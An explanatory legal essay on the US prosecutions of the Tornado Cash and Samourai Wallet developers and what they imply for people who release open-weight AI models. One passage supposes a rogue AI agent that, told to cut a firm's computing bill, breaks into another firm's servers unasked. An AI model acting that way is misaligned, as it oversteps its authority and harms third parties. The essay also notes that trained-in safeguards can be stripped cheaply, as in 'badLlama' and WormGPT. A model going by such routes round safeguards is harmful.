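# Prosecutions of privacy-tool developers and the criminal liability of people who release open-weight AI models

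## Crypto mixers, open-weight models and what makes a legal precedent

Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet are programs that make cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. In 2023 and 2024 the US Justice Department brought criminal charges against their developers, in large part because other people had used the software to launder money. The charge that produced convictions in both cases, conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. But the cases matter to people who publish AI models for anyone to download, because they also give away a tool, lose track of how it is used, and may learn later that it has done serious harm. Whether a prosecutor could charge them, and whether any would want to, depends on how the two kinds of tool work and on fairly ordinary criminal law.

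### How a mixer works

Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows account numbers but no names. Once somebody has tied an account to a person, for instance through an exchange that checks its customers' passports, anyone who knows the link can see every payment that person has made or received through the account. A mixer hides the connection between the account that sends a payment and the account that receives it.

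Suppose Ann and nine other people each pay 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a common pool, and each keeps a secret code. A week later, Ann opens a new account and uses her code to withdraw 1 ether to it. The pool's software checks a cryptographic proof that the person withdrawing made one of the ten deposits and has not already withdrawn it. The proof does not reveal which deposit it was. An observer guessing which depositor owns the new account has a one in ten chance of being right, or one in a thousand if there are a thousand deposits. Everyone deposits the same amount because if Ann had deposited and withdrawn 3.7 ether, the matching amounts would have identified her. If a thief made four of the ten deposits, four of the ten withdrawals will carry stolen money, but an observer can't tell which four, so Ann's withdrawal looks as suspicious as the thief's.

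Tornado Cash runs pools of this sort. Samourai Wallet's mixing feature merged several users' Bitcoin payments into one transaction that paid out equal amounts, so that an observer could not match payers to payouts.

Older mixers required more trust because customers sent coins to an operator, who held them for a while and sent back different ones. Bitcoin Fog was a custodial mixer of this kind. Close to $336 million in bitcoin passed through it, including $78 million linked to darknet markets, according to government figures reported by the journalists L33tz and Baydakova in their coverage of the appeal by its operator, Roman Sterlingov. A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. A custodial operator can refuse, freeze or steal customers' money. The developer of a non-custodial mixer never holds the users' money or the keys that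 move it.

Tornado Cash's pools are also immutable. Each pool is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs automatically when a user sends it a deposit or a valid withdrawal request. A federal appeals court, quoted in the regulation blog Notice & Comment, defined a mutable contract as one that "is managed by some party or group and may be changed" and an immutable contract as one that "cannot be altered or removed from the blockchain". According to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), the pool contracts irreversibly became immutable in 2020.

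Tornado Cash's pool contracts are still in use. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, has warned that the cryptography behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash is open to attack with today's computers, and has urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Nobody, including the original developers, can repair the pool contracts.

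### What a releaser gives up

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes weights as the values that determine how a model turns a user's prompt into a response. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its weights and therefore its behavior.

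An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The releaser (the person or company that publishes the weights) typically posts them on a public site such as Hugging Face, with a license and some documentation. The licenses differ a good deal. *Untangling AI Openness*, a later article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, contrasts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which users may modify and sell largely as they like, with Meta's Llama. Meta's terms list forbidden uses and require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license. Meta can sue a person who breaks these terms, but the terms don't physically prevent anyone from running the model.

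The company behind a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send their requests there. It can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, and change the model or switch it off at any time. A developer that publishes its weights loses this control over every copy that other people have downloaded. Nobel and colleagues, discussing a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, write that such a developer can no longer enforce safeguards, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. The bill would therefore have imposed duties after release that developers of frontier open-weight models could not have met.

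Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards are included when the file is copied, but they are easy to remove. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a version of Llama without its safeguards, and say a determined person could remove such protections for less than $200.

Releasing open weights is similar to deploying an immutable smart contract in that the author permanently gives up control. But a Tornado Cash pool runs the same code for everyone at one known address, and its developers could see deposits, including stolen funds, arrive on the public ledger. Downloaded weights run on other people's machines, in any number of copies and altered versions, where the releaser can't see them. A releaser has less control than the mixer developers had and usually knows less about how the release is used.

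A model can act only when somebody surrounds its weights with software that passes it tasks and lets it run code or call outside services. A model equipped like this is an AI agent, and two agents with identical weights can behave very differently if their software differs. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes harmful actions in the world that no person instructed it to take. For example, a firm might give an agent the job of cutting the firm's computing bill, and the agent might break into another firm's servers and run the work there without anyone having asked it to break in.

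That differs from ordinary misuse, in which people use a model as a tool to commit crimes, as they did with the mixers. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a system that runs on the open model GPT-J and that cybercriminals use to write malware and phishing emails. In the rogue case, one person may have fine-tuned the model, another written the software around it, and a third set it running, without any of them wanting the harm.

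### Act, mental state and other people's crimes

American criminal law generally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act. Someone who releases an open-weight model acts by publishing it, and their conduct after that consists mostly of things they did not do or could no longer do.

Lawyers rank mental states from negligence up to intent. Suppose a woman rents a van to a customer who uses it in a burglary. She was negligent if she failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. She was reckless if she noticed a serious risk and rented out the van anyway. She had knowledge if she was practically certain the van would be used in a burglary, and she acted with intent if she wanted the burglary to succeed, perhaps for a share of the takings. Negligence is the common standard in suits for damages,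 while serious federal crimes usually require knowledge or intent.

Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a jury may convict a defendant who thought a crime highly probable and took care not to find out. A harder question is what exactly a defendant must know. Someone who rents out a thousand vans can be fairly sure that a few will carry stolen goods, and someone who publishes a popular AI model can be about as sure that somebody will abuse it. Much of the argument over the mixer cases concerns whether such general knowledge is enough, or whether the defendant must have known of a particular crime.

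Two doctrines extend liability beyond the person who commits the crime. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The crime need not succeed, and the agreement need not include the people who misuse the tool. Two developers who agree to run an illegal business have therefore conspired. Aiding and abetting is helping another person's crime with the intent that it succeed, and the helper faces the same penalty as the main offender. It requires that someone else committed a crime, so it is hard to apply if a program broke into the server.

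### The three prongs of Section 1960

The statute at the center of both mixer cases is 18 U.S.C. § 1960. It threatens up to five years in prison for knowingly running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and it defines money transmitting to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means". Norris, Wenthold and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen*, set out the three conditions, any one of which makes such a business unlicensed:

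- **(A)** It operates without the state license it needs.
- **(B)** It does not comply with the federal registration requirements in a companion statute, 31 U.S.C. § 5330.
- **(C)** It involves moving funds that the defendant knows "have been derived from a criminal offense" or that are meant to promote or support unlawful activity.

The first two prongs cover failures to license or register the business, and (A) applies whether or not the defendant knew that the state required a license. A fully licensed and registered business can still violate the third, the knowledge prong, by transmitting funds that the defendant knows come from crime or are intended to support it.

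Lewellen, the client in that brief, is a Texas developer who has written a crowdfunding program called Pharos. It holds contributions in an immutable smart contract until a campaign reaches its target, refunds them if it does not, and conceals who gave. The brief is advocacy, but it shows how a developer in Lewellen's position sees the prongs. The lawyers argue that Lewellen could not meet the federal registration and reporting rules behind (B), because a developer without custody of the funds has no way to learn who the donors are. On (C), they concede "a high probability" that someone will eventually use Pharos in a way a prosecutor thinks criminal. They add that prosecutors who cannot prove actual knowledge regularly ask the judge to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance, as happened in the case against Sterlingov. Lewellen mainly argues that building a tool for moving money is different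 from moving it, so the statute should not apply at all.

### Precedent in court and in practice

Strictly, a precedent is a ruling that later courts must follow. Federal trial courts, called district courts, answer to regional courts of appeals, which answer to the Supreme Court. A published ruling by a court of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, or circuit, on the point of law it decides. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. A trial judge's ruling is not binding in other cases, and even another judge on the same court may rule the other way. Verdicts and guilty pleas carry even less weight as precedent, and no other court has to follow them. A verdict decides whether the prosecution proved its case against one defendant, and a guilty plea records one defendant's decision not to contest the charges.

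Prosecutors brought both mixer cases in the federal trial court in Manhattan, whose decisions are appealed to the Second Circuit. Mondaq's *second circuit affirms broad interpretation of federal money transmitter laws* summarizes the appeals court's decision in Goklu's case, which held that exchanging bitcoin for ordinary currency as a business is money transmitting under Section 1960. That decision binds trial judges in Manhattan, but a currency trader handles customers' money, so it does not settle whether the law covers a developer who never does. The trial judge in the case of Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, ruled in 2024 that Section 1960 does not require control over the funds, but that ruling applied only to Storm's trial.

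The one appellate victory connected with Tornado Cash is a narrow ruling on sanctions law that does not interpret Section 1960. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash and its immutable contracts on its sanctions list (NYU, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). Six users sued, lost in the district court in 2023 and won on appeal in November 2024, a reversal that the law firm Bracewell (2024) called surprising. The Fifth Circuit (2024) held that the immutable contracts are not the "property" of a foreign national or entity and that OFAC therefore had no power to block them. The ruling binds trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a judge in Manhattan need not follow it, even on sanctions.

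People also use "precedent" more loosely, to mean a prosecution that shows what prosecutors are willing to try. Developers adjust to that whatever the courts later decide. Lewellen has finished Pharos but has not published it, and in January 2025 asked a Texas court to declare publication lawful. The judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Lewellen had not plausibly alleged a "substantial threat of prosecution", and the appeal concerns only whether the suit may go ahead. By Lewellen's account, two Manhattan cases that bind no court in Texas had by then kept the program unpublished for well over a year. The mixer cases could affect AI releasers in the same way. Section 1960 is about moving money and does not cover publishing model weights, but a releaser may reasonably ask what prosecutors would do with a statute that fits such a release better.

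The main events are these, with the dates of court filings as Norris and colleagues give them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OFAC sanctions Tornado Cash |
| 21 August 2023 | Indictment in the Tornado Cash case |
| 14 February 2024 | Indictment in the Samourai Wallet case |
| 26 November 2024 | Fifth Circuit rules against the sanctions on the immutable contracts |
| January 2025 | Lewellen sues over Pharos |
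| 21 March 2025 | Treasury removes Tornado Cash from the sanctions list |
| 7 April 2025 | Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issues the memo "Ending Regulation by Prosecution" |
| 15 May 2025 | Prosecutors say they will not try the prong (B) charge against Storm |
| 30 July 2025 | Samourai developers Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill plead guilty |
| 6 August 2025 | Jury convicts Storm on the Section 1960 conspiracy count and deadlocks on two others |
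| November 2025 | Judge sentences Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four |
| 25 March 2026 | Texas district court dismisses Lewellen's suit |
| 1 July 2026 | Lewellen files the opening brief on appeal |
| 6 December 2026 | News of the Ethereum Foundation's warning to Tornado Cash users |

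## The prosecution of Roman Storm over Tornado Cash

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev created Tornado Cash in 2019. Only Storm, who lives in Washington state, has been tried in the United States. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on one conspiracy count and deadlocked on two others, which prosecutors plan to retry in April 2027. Semenov, a Russian citizen, was still at large when the law firm Foley & Lardner reviewed the case after Storm's verdict. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months. He won supervised release in February 2025 and is appealing.

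### What the founders ran

From 2020 the pool contracts needed nobody to run them, so the prosecution was largely about what the founders built and maintained around the pools: a website, a system of intermediaries called relayers, and a token called TORN.

The website let people deposit and withdraw without writing their own instructions to the contracts. Most users went through it, and government witnesses testified that the founders controlled it, as L33tz and Baydakova reported from the courtroom. The founders' company, Peppersec, raised money from a venture investor and paid for Infura, a cloud service that gives websites access to Ethereum. Storm's lawyers argue that the website moved no money. They say that when someone made a deposit, the website only read the blockchain and the user's own wallet did the rest. L33tz reports in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*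 that prosecutors replied that Tornado Cash alone carries out the withdrawals.

Relayers let users withdraw to an empty account. Ann, from the earlier example, opens a new account to receive 1 ether, but it has no money to pay Ethereum's transaction fee. If she funds it from her old account, anyone can see that the two are linked. A relayer submits the withdrawal for her, pays the fee and keeps a cut. Outsiders could run relayers for profit. Court documents described in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) showed that one relayer in 2022 was Chainalysis, the tracing firm that later helped the government build its case.

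The law firm Mayer Brown explains that TORN holders could vote on project decisions and that the founders could profit from the TORN they owned. In March 2022 the project introduced a decentralized relayer network. Prosecutors argue that this change strengthened users' anonymity and increased demand for TORN while Storm knew that hackers were using the service. They say the founders made more than $12 million. Baydakova reports in *No Acquittal For Storm Today* that Storm's lawyer Brian Klein told the judge in April 2026 that Storm had earned no money from Tornado Cash. Both statements could be true if Klein did not count money from token sales.

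Someone who only posts model weights does not run a comparable business, but someone who also hosts the model for paying customers does. Prosecutors could point to that hosting service as they pointed to the Tornado Cash website.

### Sanctions and charges

In early 2022 hackers stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization already under US sanctions. According to prosecutors, the group sent hundreds of millions of dollars of the proceeds through Tornado Cash that April and May.

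The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash itself that August, which made it illegal for US residents and companies to send or receive assets through the mixer. OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion there in three years, whereas prosecutors later put the figure at "more than $1 billion." The law firm Willkie's note *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business* (2025) puts the Lazarus Group's share at $455 million.

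The sanctions lasted a little over two and a half years. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, four months after losing in the Fifth Circuit, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. In July 2025, the Eleventh Circuit dismissed a second challenge, brought by crypto advocacy groups, at both sides' request because the delisting had left nothing to decide.

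By then the criminal case was almost two years old. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Storm and Semenov on 23 August 2023, and agents arrested Storm in Washington state the same day. The official announcement, IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), gives the three counts and their maximum sentences:

| Count | Alleged conspiracy | Maximum sentence | Jury's decision, August 2025 |
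|---|---|---|---|
| One | To launder money | 20 years | No verdict |
| Two | To operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | 5 years | Guilty |
| Three | To violate US sanctions | 20 years | No verdict |

Storm was charged only with conspiracy, so the government had to prove an agreement to commit each crime but did not have to prove that he had personally laundered anything.

Count three concerns the Lazarus Group, and in particular a wallet that OFAC had listed as the group's blocked property. The charge does not depend on the sanctions against Tornado Cash, which came after the transactions, so the Treasury's decision to lift them in 2025 did not remove its basis.

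Prosecutors alleged that hacking victims had written to the founders asking for help, and that the founders had kept the service running without checking who its customers were. They also alleged that the founders had made a change so they could announce compliance with sanctions, while agreeing in private chats that it would not work. The developers had added a Chainalysis tool to screen out sanctioned addresses, which prosecutors later dismissed as "window dressing". The private chats matter more than the quality of the screening, because adding a safeguard they expected to fail suggests that the founders wanted to look compliant. Weak screening alone might show only that the pools were hard to police.

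### The registration charge

Count two originally rested on two of the three prongs of Section 1960, according to the law firm Steptoe. These were failure to register with the federal government and transmitting funds known to come from crime. On 15 May 2025, five weeks after the Blanche memo, prosecutors told the court that they would pursue only the second of these. They cited "an abundance of caution" about how the money laundering statute defines a financial institution, according to L33tz's *Tornado Cash*. They also dropped their plan to call a witness from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that registers money transmitters.

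That left an odd charge, because prosecutors accused Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed business but no longer claimed that he should have had a license or registration. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, warned them that they were "walking a really fine line" and spoke of "the craziness of what the charge looks like". The defense argues that the knowledge prong applies only to federally registered businesses. Prosecutors answer that this would be absurd, because a business could then move unlimited criminal money so long as it had also failed to register. The structure of the statute favors the prosecutors on this point, since any one of the three conditions makes a money transmitting business "unlicensed", but it doesn't show that the founders were running such a business.

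The government also weakened one of its earlier answers when it dropped the registration theory. Judge Failla had asked whether charging Tornado Cash's developers was like charging WhatsApp's developers because criminals use the app. Prosecutors replied that financial institutions must keep transaction data and that WhatsApp is not a financial institution. Storm's lawyers now argued that this distinction no longer applied and that the money laundering count should therefore be dropped. All three counts still went to trial.

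In 2019, FinCEN published guidance that many in the industry read as exempting non-custodial services from the registration rules. L33tz reports that Judge Failla barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN at trial because registration was no longer at issue. The jury therefore convicted him without hearing how the regulator treated this type of software.

### The evidence at trial

Jury selection began in Manhattan on 14 July 2025. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the prosecution and defense seemed to accept that Storm had not personally laundered money, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some of its use was legitimate. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

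Prosecutors first tried to show how much of the money was criminal. An FBI specialist in tracing cryptocurrency told jurors that 16 big hacks and scams accounted for roughly half the money that went through the mixer between 2020 and 2022, the law firm Venable (2025) reports. The defense maintained that most of the money had no link to crime, and L33tz, whose coverage favors the defense, puts the illicit share of overall volume at 10 percent. The two figures may not cover the same period. If either is right, Storm could hardly have thought that criminal use was rare, but many deposits would still have been lawful.

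The prosecution then turned to what Storm knew, saying that people had told him repeatedly between 2020 and 2022 that Tornado Cash was helping criminals hide money. Representatives of two hacked businesses, Ronin and the crypto exchange BitMart, testified on 16 July, according to Inner City Press (2025). BitMart's witness was an outside lawyer who appeared under subpoena. Blockworks' *'He lied'* reports that lead prosecutor Kevin Mosley told jurors Storm had lied to victims by claiming he could not help them trace their money.

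The Ronin theft was the government's best example. Prosecutors said Storm had kept the service running for the thieves even after the FBI publicly identified them as the Lazarus Group. He could not claim ignorance of where that money came from as easily as someone who knew only that criminals use mixers.

Another victim's testimony may have moved jurors, but it was much weaker evidence about Tornado Cash. Hanfeng Lin, who had lost money to an online scam, testified that a fraud recovery service had advised contacting Tornado Cash about getting it back. The newsletter writer White reports that Taylor Monahan, an investigator who had traced thousands of such thefts, followed Lin's transactions and concluded that the money might never have reached the mixer. The FBI's tracing expert had not linked the money to Tornado Cash either, because nobody had asked for a trace. Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS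 agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case* reports that prosecutors then called Stephan George, an IRS criminal investigator, who said that a portion had gone there. L33tz and Baydakova reported that, under cross-examination, George had far less documentation for this trace than for an analysis of Storm's TORN tokens.

To show Storm's motives, prosecutors relied on private Telegram chats taken from Pertsev's phone. Mosley called Tornado Cash "a giant washing machine for dirty money" and promised jurors a photograph of Storm in a T-shirt showing a washing machine with the project's logo. The shirts read "I keep my Ether clean with tornado.cash", according to Protos' *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts in Tornado Cash trial* (2025). The shirt could be evidence of contempt for the law or just a bad joke. A chat message about cashing out $600 million caused the government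 some embarrassment, because prosecutors had presented it as a developer's when a reporter for the news site CoinDesk had written it. They conceded that "perhaps the indictment could have been clearer" about its source.

Prosecutors also argued that Storm could have done more to keep criminals out. One expert witness said the developers could have built a registry of users. The defense pointed to steps the developers had taken, including geographic blocking and discussions of how to block particular users. Because the pools were immutable, all of these measures were limited in what they could achieve. The founders could screen visitors to the website, but a thief could bypass it by sending instructions directly to the contracts, and screening could not recover money that had already left.

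In closing arguments, prosecutor Benjamin Gianforti called privacy a "cover story" and told jurors that "hackers were his best customers". Defense lawyer David Patton replied that Storm "very much did not want hackers and scammers to use Tornado Cash", according to Cohen, who covered the trial for Reuters. The defense compared the software to a VPN, an encrypted messaging app and a hammer, all of which people can use lawfully or unlawfully. The hammer is the weakest comparison because Storm kept running a website through which most customers used Tornado Cash, while a hammer's maker has no similar role after the sale.

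### What the verdict settles

The jurors deliberated for most of a week and returned their verdict on 6 August 2025. They marked count two guilty and left counts one and three blank on the verdict form (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). A blank means that the jurors could not agree unanimously, so the government may try those counts again. The vote on a blank count may have been eleven to one in either direction. Protos at first reported an acquittal on the sanctions count and later corrected the report.

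Registration was out of the case, so the jury could not have convicted Storm simply for failing to register. All twelve jurors must have agreed on the knowledge prong, finding an agreement to run a business that moved money its operators knew came from crime or that was intended to support crime. Knowledge is the likelier basis, since the prosecution's case was mainly about stolen funds.

The verdict form does not include the jurors' reasons. They may have thought Storm knew about the crimes but did not want them to succeed, which would fit a conviction on the knowledge prong and a deadlock on the two more serious charges. But a single juror with doubts about the tracing evidence could have produced the same result. Mayer Brown infers that the jury rejected Storm's argument that he lacked control over who used the platform. That inference is weak because Judge Failla had already ruled that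 Section 1960 does not require control over the funds, so jurors could have accepted everything the defense said about control and still convicted on count two.

The jury also did not decide how much criminal money passed through the mixer; the verdict form had no question about amounts. The prosecution, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds* that Storm's business had moved more than $1 billion in "dirty money".

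### The acquittal motion and the second trial

After the verdict, prosecutors asked Judge Failla to jail Storm as a flight risk, but she refused. She said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play", that the Section 1960 count raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues, and that Storm had every reason to stay and fight. *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions*, a guide from DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, takes the remark as a sign that the conviction would be challenged.

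On 30 September 2025, Storm moved for acquittal on all three counts. Criminal Rule 29 sets a test that is hard for a defendant to meet, because the judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could convict on it. Storm argues that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it. He also objects on venue, free speech and the reading of Section 1960. The government filed a 105-page opposition in November, according to the court reporter Lee (2026) in *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal Now*.

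On 9 March 2026, before the court had ruled on the motion, prosecutors said they would retry counts one and three and asked for a trial date in October, according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). The defense said it was premature to set a date. Judge Failla heard argument on the motion for more than three hours on 9 April, mainly about venue and about when continuing to run a service becomes a conspiracy with its criminal users. Both sides have also argued over *Cox*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling on an internet provider's liability for its customers' piracy.

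The judge first set the retrial for 26 October 2026, subject to her ruling on the motion. On 25 August, with the motion still undecided, she postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027. If convicted on both counts at the retrial, Storm could face up to 40 years in prison. He also awaits sentencing on count two, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

If she denies the motion, the conviction on count two will stand and the retrial can go ahead. If she grants it in full, there will be no retrial, but the government can appeal the decision to overturn the guilty verdict. Either way, the question of what Section 1960 requires of a software developer would probably reach the Second Circuit. If the appeal has to wait for a retrial and a sentence, an answer is unlikely before 2028.

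### Why New York

Venue is the question of which district may hold the trial. A defendant generally has a right to be tried where the crime took place. For a conspiracy, this means a district where the conspirators made their agreement or where at least one of them committed an "overt act", a step taken to carry out the agreement. Neither Storm nor the other founders lived in New York.

Prosecutors offered several connections to the city. An investor in Peppersec was there and exchanged messages with the founders. A hacker who used Tornado Cash and the lawyer who contacted the team on BitMart's behalf were also there. Peppersec had also paid Infura, which had an account at a Manhattan bank.

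The defense disputed each of them. It said that the investor's money and messages had nothing to do with any crime, and that the hacker had used Tornado Cash to put starting funds in a wallet before the hack, not to launder the proceeds. It said Peppersec had paid Infura either in cryptocurrency or into an account in Buffalo, which is in a different federal district. It also argued that paying for the website's infrastructure did not further a conspiracy, because the website was separate from the pools. Judge Failla pushed back on this point, asking whether the website was not the main way people reached Tornado Cash.

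She had expressed doubts about venue before the trial, and jurors asked about it during their deliberations. The investor seems to be the government's strongest link to New York, since the founders themselves raised money for the company. But that link supports venue only if the company's funding helped carry out the charged conspiracy. The hacker and BitMart's lawyer were outsiders, and it is hard to see how anything they did counts as a step that a founder took in New York.

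Courts have ruled both ways on venue in other crypto cases. In 2025 another judge in the same court overturned the convictions of Avraham Eisenberg, who had borrowed more than $100 million in cryptocurrency from the trading platform Mango Markets and disappeared with it. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had relied partly on the Manhattan staff of a vendor to an exchange Eisenberg used. The judge held that they had not shown that an essential part of the commodities offenses took place in the district. Prosecutors are appealing, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. Eisenberg's case is only a partial guide to Storm's, because one overt act in the district can be enough to establish venue for a conspiracy. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals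 court in Washington, D.C., found that the government had adequately tied Sterlingov's conduct to that city in the Bitcoin Fog case.

A releaser could face the same dispute, since someone in Manhattan will have downloaded any popular open-weight model. Under the conspiracy test, that download alone should not be enough, because a stranger who downloads a file is not a party to the releaser's agreement with colleagues. Prosecutors might answer that the releaser caused the transfer by offering the file to everyone. If a court accepted that argument, prosecutors could choose almost any district in the country. They would usually not need it, because a company that releases models is likely to have an investor, a customer or an office in New York.

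The choice of district also determines which appeals court's rulings apply, so someone in Texas who releases an open-weight model could not rely on Fifth Circuit decisions if prosecutors brought the case in Manhattan. If Storm won on venue alone, prosecutors could try to bring the case again in Washington state, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that a trial in the wrong district does not prevent a second trial in the right one.

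## The guilty pleas of the Samourai Wallet developers

On 30 July 2025, as lawyers gave closing arguments in Storm's trial, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill pleaded guilty in the same federal court. They had founded Samourai Wallet, with Rodriguez as chief executive and Hill as chief technology officer. They had fought charges much like Storm's for fifteen months.

### The wallet and its servers

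Samourai Wallet was a phone app for storing and spending bitcoin. Its founders began work on it around 2015, and users downloaded it more than 100,000 times. The app was non-custodial, meaning that the private keys needed to spend the bitcoin stayed on each user's phone. But according to the Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment*, its two privacy features depended on servers that the founders ran, and the founders charged a fee for each feature.

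Samourai added its mixer, Whirlpool, in 2019. Suppose Ann wants to mix 1 bitcoin in the pool for 0.05-bitcoin units. The app splits her money into 19 pieces of about 0.05 bitcoin each, takes Samourai's fee and returns any change. For each piece, a coordinator server picks four others of the same size that are already in the pool. A single transaction then moves all five to new addresses, so an observer has a one in five chance of guessing which is Ann's. Her pieces go through further rounds at no charge until she takes them out, and each round gives the observer more possibilities.

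Ricochet, the older feature, sent a payment through several extra addresses, so an exchange checking where the money came from might miss a criminal source. The founders advertised Ricochet as a way to "stump the blacklists" and to guard against unjust account closures, which law-abiding users of privacy tools also face.

Samourai was much easier to shut down than Tornado Cash because it relied on servers. On the day of the arrests in April 2024, US and Icelandic authorities seized its web servers and domain, and prosecutors served a warrant on Google's app store. "Samourai Wallet is now closed for business," an official said in the IRS announcement, *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged* (2024).

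Prosecutors also said the founders had kept enough data on their servers to undo the mixing for users of the mobile app. L33tz's *US Government Seeks Maximum Sentence For Keonne Rodriguez And William Hill* explains that users who did not run their own Bitcoin node sent Samourai an extended public key, which reveals a wallet's addresses but cannot be used to spend from them. Hill said the app needed this key to calculate balances and that the design affected only about 20 percent of users. Having the data would have made it harder for the founders to argue that they could not trace the money, though it does not prove that they looked at the data.

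In *New Samourai Indictment Paints Anonymity As A Crime*, L33tz also objects that prosecutors used "Samourai" for both the company and the app, which could make steps that software carried out on a user's phone look like things the founders had done. The complaint is fair for the splitting of coins but weaker for the matching of users, which took place on the founders' server.

### Criminal money and criminal customers

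More than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $2 billion at the time, passed through the two features. Prosecutors first alleged $100 million in criminal proceeds, then at least $250 million in June 2025. The government's final figures, in the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), are more than $237 million in criminal proceeds and more than $6 million in fees.

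By the government's final figures, about 12 percent of the money was criminal. The true share may be higher, because investigators could count only what they could trace through a tool built to prevent tracing. The figures are consistent with the claim by Rodriguez's lawyers, reported in DL News' *Samourai Wallet dev gets max sentence*, that tens of thousands of ordinary people had "overwhelmingly" used the wallet for legitimate privacy.

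The founders' messages were more damaging than the totals. When someone in a WhatsApp chat asked Rodriguez what mixing was, he replied "money laundering for bitcoin". A user of the darknet forum Dread asked how to "clean dirty BTC" and "never get caught", and Hill recommended Whirlpool. The founders' marketing materials listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" among the expected customers. After hackers broke into a large social media platform in July 2020, the founders followed the proceeds in real time, and Rodriguez publicly urged the hackers to "feed" the proceeds into Whirlpool. Prosecutors said he also decided to offer a 20 percent discount on Whirlpool fees because of the hack. The hackers chose a rival mixer, and the founders said online that they were disappointed.

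Some of this evidence is weak on its own. A 2022 post from the company's Twitter account, "Welcome new Russian oligarch Samourai Wallet users", could well be a joke. The exchange about the hackers shows what the founders wanted, but the hackers' money never reached Samourai. Hill's reply on Dread is stronger evidence, because the user had asked for help with dirty money and Hill gave it.

### The call to FinCEN

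On 23 August 2023, the day the Storm indictment became public, prosecutors called two employees of FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, to ask about Samourai. Andrew Chan, one of the prosecutors, summarized the call in an email to supervisors that day. The employees had said that FinCEN's guidance generally focused on custody, so Samourai's lack of custody would "strongly suggest that Samourai is NOT acting as an MSB" (a money services business, which has to register). Prosecutors could argue that Samourai had functional control of the money, but Chan wrote that this "could be a difficult argument for us" because the guidance had never addressed it. The employees did not know what FinCEN's policy committee would decide.

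A grand jury indicted the founders six months later. Their lawyers learned of the call only on 1 April 2025, after specifically requesting any communications with FinCEN. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favors the accused. Hill's lawyer, Burlingame (2025), wrote to the judge on behalf of both defendants that the disclosure deadline had passed in May 2024. The letter requested a hearing on the delay and a remedy. According to Burlingame, FinCEN had told prosecutors that Samourai was not a money transmitter, and the same prosecutors had then charged its founders with operating without a license. Burlingame argued that the delay had already done harm, because a magistrate judge who knew about the call might not have confined Rodriguez to his home for nearly a year.

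Prosecutors replied that there was nothing to remedy. According to L33tz, in *SDNY Petitions Court To Deny Samourai Wallet Hearing*, they described the call as the "informal, individual opinion" of two employees who could not speak for FinCEN. They said that legal opinions are not *Brady* material, that the defense had received this opinion well before trial, and that FinCEN's guidance is not binding. They added that the case was driven by money laundering.

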